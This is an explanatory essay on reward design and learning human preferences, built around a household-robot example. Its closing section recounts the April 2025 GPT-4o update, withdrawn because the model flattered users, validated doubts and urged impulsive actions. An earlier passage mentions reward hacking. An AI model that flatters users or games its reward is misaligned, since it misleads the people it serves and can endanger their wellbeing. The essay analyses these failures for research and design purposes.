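The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. It starts from four conditions that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s. The conditions concern preferences between gambles,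 because the robot's actions have uncertain results.

*Completeness* means the owner can compare any two gambles. Indifference satisfies the condition, but being torn, as someone might be between justice and mercy, violates it.

*Transitivity* means that if the owner prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. People break this rule when different features catch their attention in different comparisons. The owner might prefer A to B because A is cleaner, B to C because B is quicker, and C to A because C is quieter. No scores assigned to A, B and C can match all three preferences.

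*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner breaks this rule if she would refuse any chance of injury to her child, however small, in return for a cleaner kitchen.

*Independence* means that a user's preference between two gambles does not change when each is mixed with the same third gamble. If she prefers scrubbing to rinsing, she should prefer a coin toss between scrubbing and dusting to one between rinsing and dusting.

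A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose the owner wants the cleanest kitchen possible while average noise stays at or below 5. Scrubbing gives a cleanliness of 10 but a noise of 8, which is over the limit, so she has to choose wiping, which gives 3 and 4. Now suppose a coin toss decides each evening whether the robot works. Scrubbing then gives an average cleanliness of 5 and noise of 4, which is within the limit, while wiping gives 1.5 and 2, so she prefers scrubbing, although the coin toss is the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that constrained goals can fall outside their definition of a rational goal. Excluding them seems fair for noise, since a low average doesn't help a child who has been woken, but less fair for a monthly water budget, where the total matters.

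A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. As with the earlier comparisons, the only changes we can make to these numbers are adding the same constant to all of them and/or multiplying them all by the same positive factor.

### The extra condition for sequences

A robot needs a number at each step, but the four conditions only supply one for a complete history. The designer could reward each step by how much it raises the value of the history so far, but computing this might require remembering everything the robot has done. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step.

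Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures and put the same event, such as an hour of charging, in front of both. The event must multiply the strength of the owner's preference between the futures by a number between 0 and 1, and the number must be the same for every pair of futures. It may differ from one event to another. The five conditions hold if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ exist such that:

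value of (event, then future) = r(event) + γ(event) × value of future

With one fixed γ, this is the discounted return the robot already uses. The condition means that past events can weaken a preference about the future but can't reverse it, and many household rules break this condition.

### A rule about two cloths

Suppose the robot has a red cloth and a blue cloth, and always cleans the kitchen before the bathroom. The owner doesn't mind which cloth it uses in which room, as long as it uses a different one in each. Two policies are therefore acceptable (red then blue, and blue then red), and two are not (red in both rooms, and blue in both rooms).

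No Markov reward can score both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones if the state contains only the room. Write K for the reward in the kitchen and B for the reward in the bathroom:

- The two acceptable policies together earn K(red) + γB(blue) + K(blue) + γB(red).
- The two unacceptable ones together earn K(red) + γB(red) + K(blue) + γB(blue).

These totals are equal, so at least one unacceptable policy must do as well as one of the acceptable ones.

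This is a household version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid may go in any direction, as long as it always goes the same way. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. In a small environment with known rules, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or prove that none exists.

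The designer can add the colour of the last cloth to the state, which makes the rule easy to reward, or settle for one acceptable policy, for example by giving 1 for red in the kitchen and 1 for blue in the bathroom. With the second option, a perfectly trained robot behaves well. But a robot that is still learning would get the wrong guidance, because using red in both rooms earns some reward, while using blue in the kitchen and red in the bathroom, which the owner would be happy with, earns nothing.

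### What happens to several rewards at once

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a designer who already has several reward functions can replace them with one. They require the replacement to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because a learner in a complex task rarely finds the best policy. They prove that this is possible only if the rule for combining the rewards amounts to a weighted sum. Except in special cases, the following rules have no single-reward equivalent:

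| Rule | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Compare policies by safety, and look at cleanliness only to break ties |
| Worst case | Judge each policy by whichever of cleanliness and quiet is doing worse |
| Thresholds | Count how many goals reach their required level |
| Constraint | Clean as well as possible, provided that quiet reaches a set level |

A weighted sum can miss a sensible compromise. Suppose noisy scrubbing scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, staying on the charger scores 0 and 10, and wiping by hand scores 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, wiping gets 4 and the better of the other two gets at least 5, so the weighted sum never selects wiping.

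However, a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum if the robot keeps a record of the evening. The designer could give a reward at the end of the evening equal to the lower of the two scores. Wiping would earn 4 and the others 0. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule this out, because it compares rewards over the same states, and this one needs a running record of cleanliness and noise. But the robot would get no reward signal until the evening ends.

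A similar limit has been proved for caution. Most people would understand an owner who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. But when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce a return that matches a risk-averse version of an ordinary return for every possible sequence of steps. Instructions about what the robot could do are also hard to express as a reward. "Always be able to get back to the charger" has an equivalent reward in any one home, but the designer has to know that home in detail to write it, and the reward may fail in another home.

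Using several rewards instead of one removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the cloths, one reward could count uses of red and another uses of blue, with a minimum for each.

### The dispute over scalar reward

The best-known argument for a single reward is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). It is mainly about intelligence, and proposes that an agent maximising one reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, language, social skills and other abilities in the process. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, for example, would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where they go and perhaps persuade young children to make less mess. A footnote distinguishes this proposal from the reward hypothesis,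 but the paper does state that a single reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives.

Silver and colleagues' best point for the owner's robot is that a reward can come from any source, including a person's judgment of the whole result. Someone who can recognize a good result can give it one number that reflects many considerations, without anyone writing down the weights. Their remark about risk seems to contradict Skalse and Abate because they let the environment, which produces the reward, depend on the whole history, while Skalse and Abate's theorem is about rewards that depend on the current state and action.

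In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that agents should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. They pointed to strict priorities and to compromises that no weighted sum selects, such as wiping by hand in the example above. They also argued from biology, since animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, and food is worth more to a hungry animal. This last argument is weaker than the others, because hunger can be part of the state.

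The case for keeping goals separate is most persuasive when priorities change. If a child goes to stay with grandparents for a week, the noise of a cleaning robot matters less. A robot with separate estimates of cleanliness and noise can apply new weights at once, but one that has learned only the merged total has to learn again. Separate estimates also let the owner see which goal the robot sacrificed when something goes wrong. They help most with changes that nobody foresaw, because a designer who had foreseen the visit could have included it in the state and handled the change with one reward.

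Silver and colleagues argue that maximising a single reward is the more general problem, so solving it will also solve special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that their approach is more general, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. Their claim is true but does little to settle the disagreement, because an agent with a list of rewards still needs a rule for choosing when its objectives conflict.

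Since 2025, work has shifted towards particular kinds of goals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a result from the 1950s, dropping continuity and keeping the other three conditions. The owner's goals then need a list of numbers that the robot compares in order, looking at the second only when the first is tied. If she would accept no added risk of one very bad outcome, two numbers are enough, the first for the chance of avoiding that outcome and the second for everything else. The best policies for such a list keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, whereas those properties can be lost with constrained goals.

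A large penalty can come close to a strict priority. If an injury subtracts 1,000 points and scrubbing adds 5, a robot maximising a single reward will scrub whenever the added risk of injury is below 0.5%, and the designer can lower that limit by raising the penalty. Under a strict priority on safety, the robot should never leave its charger if every movement adds even a one-in-a-billion chance of tripping someone, which is probably not what most owners mean when they say that safety comes first.

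*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that a goal with constraints may have no best policy except a random one, such as scrubbing on a random half of the evenings, while a single reward always has a best policy that involves no chance. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that merging objectives lets a gain in helpfulness offset a breach of privacy or safety, and that larger models do not remove this problem.

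*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that merging goals into one reward can cause problems even when everyone agrees on the ideal result. Suppose a robot's work has to pass three checks: clean pans, low noise and no breakages. If the robot is rewarded only for passing all three, it gets nothing for partial success, so a robot that never passes them all has nothing to learn from. If the reward is the share of checks passed, a quiet job with clean pans and a broken glass scores the same as a quiet job with dirty pans and no breakages. A weighted sum can separate the two, but someone has to decide how much clean pans matter relative to avoiding breakages.

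### Whether the owner has settled the trade-off

The three possible failures need different remedies, so the designer should check for each one separately.

| What the owner wants | Could one reward express it? | Would her feedback reveal it? | Has she decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing by day, silence while the child sleeps | Yes, if the state includes the child | Only if the log records whether the child was asleep | Yes |
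| A different cloth in each room | Yes, if the state includes the last cloth | Only if each recording shows both rooms | Yes |
| No added risk to the child, however small | Not exactly, though a large penalty comes close | Rarely, because she seldom sees the risk | Perhaps, until she considers what it would cost |
| A clean kitchen for guests arriving soon, and a child who has just fallen asleep | Not until she has a ranking to express | No, although she will answer if forced to choose | No |

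Better sensors and logs help with the sleeping child and the cloths, but not with the evening with the guests, because the owner's preferences are incomplete. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues does not apply to her on that evening, since it covers only people whose goals already satisfy its conditions.

A reward model still assigns rewards to scrubbing and silence when the owner is torn between them. If she picks each recording half the time, Bradley-Terry gives both the same reward, as it would if she did not care. Any small bonus for faster scrubbing then puts scrubbing ahead, so a robot that maximises reward will scrub every time, even though the owner has never decided between the two.

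## Keeping goals separate, and asking the person when they conflict

When guests are due and the child has just fallen asleep, a robot with a single reward can't tell that its owner's goals conflict. If it has learned cleanliness and quiet as separate rewards, it can at least detect that the best plan for one is a poor plan for the other. It then needs either a rule for choosing between them or a good way to ask her.

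### Sorting demonstrations by goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations, usually assuming that they all serve the same goal. The multi-intention version sorts the demonstrations into groups and fits a reward function to each. It would suit an owner who has demonstrated cleaning the kitchen on twenty evenings, if her child was asleep on some of them and nobody recorded which.

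*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that Babes and colleagues published in 2011. It starts with a guess at each reward function and then alternates two steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each demonstration came from each reward function.
2. Refit each reward function, counting every demonstration in proportion to its probability.

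Suppose someone who wants cleanliness would scrub the pans with probability 0.8, and someone who wants quiet would scrub them with probability 0.1. If the two goals are equally common, the probability that a demonstration of scrubbing came from someone who wants cleanliness is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. In the next step, it counts as 0.89 of a demonstration of cleanliness and 0.11 of a demonstration of quiet.

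The designer has to choose the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim removed that requirement in 2012 by using a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that infers the number from the data. But such methods need a lot of computing when movements are continuous. The 2011 method also assigns each whole demonstration to one goal, which is wrong if the child falls asleep while the owner is scrubbing. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the goal change partway through, but it needs a model of how each action changes the situation.

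Choosing the wrong number of groups can make a method sort demonstrations less accurately. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) shows this with simulated robots. In one task, the demonstrations came from six expert policies. When the designer set the number of groups to six, an older method sorted them with a score of 0.90 out of a perfect 1. The score fell to 0.74 with three groups and 0.62 with twelve. The paper's own method, which groups similar demonstrations before learning a reward for each group, scored 1.00 without being given the number of groups.

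In another task, where a robot arm reached for targets, the new method found twelve groups although the researchers had trained six experts. Each expert sometimes reached with its elbow up and sometimes with its elbow down, and the method separated the two. Mone and colleagues count this as an advantage because a user can then choose the elbow position. But the true reward depended only on where the fingertip ended up, so there were twice as many groups as goals. Taking the higher of the rewards learned for the split groups cut the distance to the true reward from 0.71 to 0.54, where 0 is a match.

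A homeowner's demonstrations can fall into several groups even when she has only one goal. For example, she may scrub with her left hand on some days and her right on others. A group may also consist of a mistake she makes whenever she is tired. The designer should therefore show her an example from each group and ask what she was trying to do.

### Three rules for one choice

Once the robot has a separate reward for each goal, it can score every behaviour with a list of numbers, called a *reward vector*. Suppose it can scrub the pans with a machine (A), wipe everything by hand (B) or leave the pans to soak (C). The first number in each vector scores cleanliness and the second scores quiet, both from 0 to 10.

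| Rule | A (9, 2) | B (5, 5) | C (3, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.7 for cleanliness and 0.3 for quiet | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | A |
| Best worst score | 2 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Quiet at least 7, then cleanliness | Too loud | Too loud | 3 | C |

All three rules use the same scores, and each picks a different behaviour.

Here too, no choice of weights would select the compromise of wiping by hand (B), because B beats A only if the weight on cleanliness is below 3/7 and beats C only if it is above 2/3.

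The robot could also alternate evenings between A and C. That gives an average of (6, 5.5), which is better than B on both goals. Whether it is better for the owner depends on whether she cares about averages. She may if she thinks about the state of the kitchen over a month, but not if a loud evening wakes the child. The worst-score rule favors alternating if the robot applies it to the average, but favors B if the robot applies it to each evening.

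The rules also depend on different properties of the scores. Adding 4 to every quiet score would leave all the predicted answers unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix the zero point of a reward. But the behaviours would then score (9, 6), (5, 9) and (3, 13), and A would have the highest worst score instead of B. A designer who wants to use worst scores or minimum levels therefore has to anchor each scale, for instance by asking the owner which noise level is barely acceptable. Ranking by a weighted sum depends on the units of the scores but not on their zero points.

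The owner's choices can give some evidence of her rule. If she picks B when she sees all three options, and the scores are right, she is not using fixed weights. But she may want the robot to choose differently from how she chooses on a given evening, and how it should choose for her is a value judgement. She is the obvious person to make that judgement in her own kitchen, but a partner or neighbour affected by the noise also has a claim, and a landlord or a law may set a limit that she cannot waive. If none of them decides, the designer makes the decision for them by picking a default.

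### One reward model per teacher

Separate rewards are easier to learn when the designer knows who gave each piece of feedback. Cobot used this information to keep a separate value function for each user. A distributional reward model, by contrast, shows that the answers vary but doesn't identify the goal behind each one.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, fit one reward model to each teacher's comparisons and train several policies on the results. The process has three stages:

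1. The learner explores without any reward, to collect varied behaviour for the teachers to judge.
2. Each teacher compares pairs of short clips, and the system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers.
3. Six policies learn at the same time, each with its own weights on the teachers' rewards. They share their recorded experience, and the system rescores it whenever the reward models change.

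The last two stages repeat throughout training. The weights between teachers do not come from feedback. The system produces a range of compromises, and somebody then has to pick one.

The main tests used two scripted teachers in each of four simulated tasks. In a running task, for example, one teacher preferred speed and the other a slow gait that saved energy. Adikari and colleagues compared their system with several others, including these two:

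- **Pooled.** One reward model learns from both teachers' comparisons, as in standard RLHF, and one policy learns from that model.
- **Averaged.** Each teacher has a separate reward model, but a single policy learns from the average of the two.

Both made almost no progress in any of the four tasks. The researchers show this only as flat learning curves, so the gap is hard to quantify. They do compare their own system numerically with an ideal version trained on the teachers' true preferences. In the running task, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the ideal version scores 1, their system scored above 0.9 for both teachers, even when the teachers disagreed much more strongly. In a hopping task, it earned 81% to 87% of the ideal version's return at the standard level of disagreement.

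The comparison favours the new system in one respect, because it had six policies while the pooled and averaged systems had only one each. For each teacher, the researchers reported the best recent result from any of the six, so the two teachers' best results could come from different policies. A household with one robot cannot run one policy for the parent and another for the teenager at the same time.

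Averaging also probably doesn't fully explain the flat curves. The six policies start with weights spread evenly between the teachers, so some of them train on nearly the same average. When the researchers stopped the policies from sharing experience, performance fell more than when they removed either of two other parts of the system. The single-policy systems had no other policies to learn from, which may explain much of their failure.

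A fairer baseline also trains six policies but learns from pooled comparisons. In the running task, the researchers scored each method's best single compromise, giving the worse-off teacher twice the weight of the other. The system with separate models scored 4,886 and the pooled one 3,313. On a broader measure of the six policies' quality and variety, the separate models did clearly better in one of the four tasks and about the same in the others.

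Adikari and colleagues also ran a small trial with human feedback, acting as the teachers themselves. Each gave 200 comparisons, and one of the resulting policies moved in a way that suited both. The trial shows that the method can run on human answers, but it doesn't show how well it would work with people who change their minds or misunderstand the task.

If one owner has two goals, the designer could treat each goal as a teacher and ask her separately "Which kitchen is cleaner?" and "Which robot was quieter?" She might find these questions easier than "Which do you prefer?" because neither requires her to settle the trade-off. But the six policies would still learn from weighted sums, so they might never find a compromise like B. A rule that gives extra weight to the worse-off teacher did about as well in the running task.

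### A written reward as evidence

Some conflicts involve goals that nobody thought to mention. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a reward function by hand and tests it in a few settings. They propose that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what she wanted in those settings, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere.

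Their update rule assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her own standards, in the settings she had in mind:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

V is how good the resulting behaviour is in the test settings if the candidate is her true reward. Z is the sum of exp(β × value) over every reward she could have written, with value measured by that same candidate. β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

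Suppose a designer tests a mopping robot only in homes with tiled floors. She could write a reward that makes it mop or one that makes it stay on its charger, and she writes the first. If a mopped floor is worth 4 to her and β = 1, the probability of this choice is exp(4) / (exp(4) + 1), or about 98%. If mopping is a nuisance to her and its value is −4, the probability is about 2%. The robot can therefore infer with fair confidence that she wants tiled floors mopped.

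Her choice gives no information about wooden floors because none of the test homes has one. A candidate that assigns 5 to mopping wood and another that assigns −8 fit her choice equally well. Both stay as likely as they were at the start, even if the reward she wrote gives wood a positive number.

In the planning step, the robot draws a sample of candidate rewards from its updated beliefs and looks for the behaviour whose lowest value across the sample is as high as possible:

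chosen behaviour = argmax over behaviours of (min over sampled rewards of the behaviour's value)

Suppose the sample contains three rewards. Mopping a wooden floor is worth 5 under two of them and −8 under the third, while leaving it alone is worth 0 under all three. A robot that maximised the average reward would mop, since mopping averages about 0.67. The cautious robot compares the worst value for each action, −8 for mopping and 0 for leaving the floor alone, so it doesn't mop.

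Like the worst-score rule in the kitchen, this step depends on where zero is set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the typical behaviour from the training settings worked best. It makes the robot fall back on what it did there. They also found it safer to take the worst case at each step than over a whole route, because a small sample may contain one reward that penalises lava and another that penalises some other hazard, but none that penalises both.

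The tests took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target, but the robot also encountered lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious robot mostly went around it. This held even when the robots had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when the designer had written the reward in terms of a classifier's guesses about the terrain. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the cautious robot because it had to infer what the designer wanted from terrain the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out what it should be unsure about.

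A reviewer for NIPS, which accepted the work, admired the formulation but thought the experiments were the weak part because they were toy problems. The researchers name other limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and it works only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. It also assumes that the designer's errors follow a simple random pattern, so it doesn't account for mistakes she would make every time.

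*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) later tried to give the robot more evidence by letting a designer write a separate reward for each test setting. It treats these rewards as observations of one underlying reward. A designer may find it easier to write one reward for a tiled flat and another for a carpeted house than a single reward that suits both.

Others keep the written reward and limit the harm it can do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a traffic system rewarded for average speed, which could lead vehicles to block motorway entrances. Its method uses people's comparisons to correct the reward, on the view that a few targeted changes may be enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead makes the learner change its behaviour less when the reward is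 likely to be wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

A cautious robot misses some good outcomes that it could have secured by asking. Suppose the robot in the kitchen does not know whether the owner's weights are 0.7 for cleanliness and 0.3 for quiet or the reverse, and considers both equally likely. With the second set of weights, A is worth 4.1, B 5 and C 7.2. On average across the two sets, A is worth 5.5, B 5 and C 6.0, so if the robot doesn't ask, it should choose C and leave the pans to soak.

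If the robot asks and she answers correctly, it will choose A, worth 6.9, half the time and C, worth 7.2, the other half. The average is 7.05, which is 1.05 more than without asking. The robot should ask when interrupting her lowers the value by less than that.

The value of her answer depends on what the robot already believes. If it is 90% sure that she puts quiet first, the same answer is worth only 0.21. If it is unsure only whether the weight for cleanliness is 0.7 or 0.6, the answer is worth nothing, because A is best in both cases. An answer that applies to ten similar evenings is worth ten times as much as an answer for one.

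Someone has to weigh how disruptive an interruption is against the value of a clean kitchen on a single scale, and the disruption depends on the time of day. A question at breakfast disrupts little, but one that wakes the child defeats its purpose, so it makes sense to ask about foreseeable conflicts in advance.

This calculation can also discourage the robot from asking when it is confident but wrong. A robot that has wrongly become 98% sure that a dirty cloth is fine will calculate that asking about it is nearly worthless. The designer should therefore schedule some checks that do not depend on the robot's confidence.

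### Choosing what to ask

When several questions are possible, researchers often pick the one with the highest *expected information*:

expected information = uncertainty about her answer − the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her true reward

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the table, the robot again thinks the owner is equally likely to put cleanliness or quiet first.

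| Question | Chance of the first answer if cleanliness comes first | Chance if quiet comes first | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub with the machine, or soak? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| This careful wipe, or another just like it? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A careful wipe, or one that breaks a glass? | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The second question shows why the formula needs its second term. The robot cannot predict the answer at all, but only because the owner would pick at random.

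*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used this measure to extend inverse reward design. In its example, Alice wants a program to book cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight, which is non-stop and costs $7, and never notices that the reward leaves out her preference against overnight flights.

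The program cannot learn this from her finished reward, which shows only what she considers best among the flights she tested. So it offers her two rewards, one that would choose a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 one shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. In tests with simulated users, as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new settings than ordinary inverse reward design did.

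### Telling the person what the robot is unsure about

People neglect some goals while teaching because they cannot attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for signs of this in demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. If the teacher cares about keeping the cup upright, its angle hardly varies between demonstrations. If its distance from a laptop varies a lot, she may not care about that distance or may not have been thinking about it. The robot then names that feature and asks for new demonstrations.

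Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real robot arm. The robot either just asked for more demonstrations, first showed what it had learned, or said which feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with the plain request and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour. These differences are statistically clear but small. When the robot named a feature, the system also gave the new demonstrations more weight on that feature, which contributed to the result. The researchers supplied the correct feature every time, so the study did not test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

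A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects do not matter. It then picks the comparisons expected to provide the most information, which mostly concern the neglected features.

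In simulation, this beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of one task. In a study with 12 people, the better starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported. However, explanations did not significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and people did not clearly prefer having them.

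The researchers also compared the explained questions with the explained demonstrations from their earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for questions (3.8) than for demonstrations (31.7). Overall workload was also lower for questions (17.4 compared with 24.2), but that difference could be due to chance. The two studies also involved different people.

### What more questions cannot settle

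More feedback of the ordinary kind can sometimes do the same job as separate reward models. If the log records whether the child is asleep, a single reward model with enough data can learn both of the owner's rankings. Separate models need enough data for each goal. The system with one model per teacher used 3,900 comparisons from each scripted teacher in the running task, although 260 were enough for adequate behaviour. In the small human trial, people took up to half an hour to make 200 comparisons. At that pace, each goal would take up to about 40 minutes with 260 comparisons and nearly ten hours with 3,900.

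*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible. For example, feedback given in a home without wooden floors cannot show how the owner feels about mopping wood. The paper proposes choosing informative environments first and then choosing the questions. The best type of feedback depends on how much is available. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when there were only five pieces of feedback, while comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited.

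Asking more questions also tires people, and tired people give worse answers. If the owner answers the question about scrubbing and soaking correctly 90% of the time, each answer carries 0.53 bits of information. If her accuracy falls to 70%, each answer carries only 0.12 bits. A robot that still assumes 90% accuracy will also become too confident about what she wants. The study of comparisons by Merker and colleagues cannot show how soon accuracy would fall at home, since people answered only ten questions per task. The designer could have the robot repeat an old question now and then, and stop asking for a while if the owner's answers become less consistent.

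The way the robot asks can also change the answer. An explanation such as "I am unsure about noise" works by drawing attention to noise, but it may draw it away from everything else. When Merker and colleagues simulated people who considered only the named feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse if only one feature had been neglected. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features herself.

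This matters most when goals conflict, because the robot needs to learn how the person balances them. On the evening with the guests, it should mention both the dirty pans and the sleeping child, and offer a compromise such as wiping by hand now and scrubbing in the morning. The designer can test the wording beforehand by describing the same evening to the owner twice, a few days apart, starting once with the guests and once with the child. If the owner's answer changes with the order, the robot should not store either answer as her preference. It can choose the option that is easiest to undo and ask her again that evening.

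## Using feedback from the users of a deployed assistant

The developer of a chat assistant may have hundreds of millions of users and, unlike a household robot with one owner, cannot ask most of them the same question again. The developer learns about most users only from what they do while using the assistant, such as pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, writing a follow-up message, editing a draft, or coming back the next day. This feedback costs the developer almost nothing, but the person who rates an answer often cannot check it and may have a stake in its content.

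### What each signal can express

A user who has quarrelled with her sister might ask a chat assistant who was in the wrong. She has two partial goals, to feel better tonight and to be on good terms with her sister next month. If the assistant tells her she did nothing wrong, she will probably press thumbs up, which reflects only the first goal.

| Signal | What it may show about quality | What else it may express |
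|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The answer helped | Thanks for trying, pleasure at being agreed with, a good mood |
| Thumbs down | The answer was wrong or useless | Dislike of an unwelcome truth, or anger about something else |
| Follow-up message | The first answer had a fault | A new wish, a change of mind, or a polite way of leaving |
| Edit | The replaced words were wrong | Personal style, or a new purpose for the text |
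| Continued use | The assistant is useful | Habit, dependence, or a taste for reassurance |

People sometimes praise a robot that is struggling, and they may also thank a chatbot for a failed attempt. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, suggests learning from actions such as edits, returned purchases and repeated requests, because people are unlikely to return a purchase just to be polite. But actions have other biases, and Kongsilp has not tested the idea.

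Follow-up messages contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but many of them reflect only one person's preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They collected messages in which users rephrased a request, pointed out a fault or asked for clarification. A language model judged that 47.9% of these would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A developer who trains a shared assistant on the rest will teach it to apply individual users' preferences, such as a vegan diet, to everyone.

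### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

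OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the flattery, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

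Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To see how that can happen, suppose the combined reward scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. The candid answer still leads by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.10 after any two, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 after all three.

Before release, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said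 that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It reversed the update because, besides giving irritating compliments, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health and risky behaviour.

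Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, rely more on hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

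Both accounts come from the company, which called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal. The case is strong evidence that favourable ratings can accompany a bad update, but much weaker evidence about how much of the damage the ratings caused.

### What counts as sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which an assistant endorses a claim, a preference or a user's view of herself when it should correct, qualify or resist it. The definition is limited to inappropriate agreement because a test that counted every agreement as sycophancy would penalise an assistant for confirming that seven times eight is 56.

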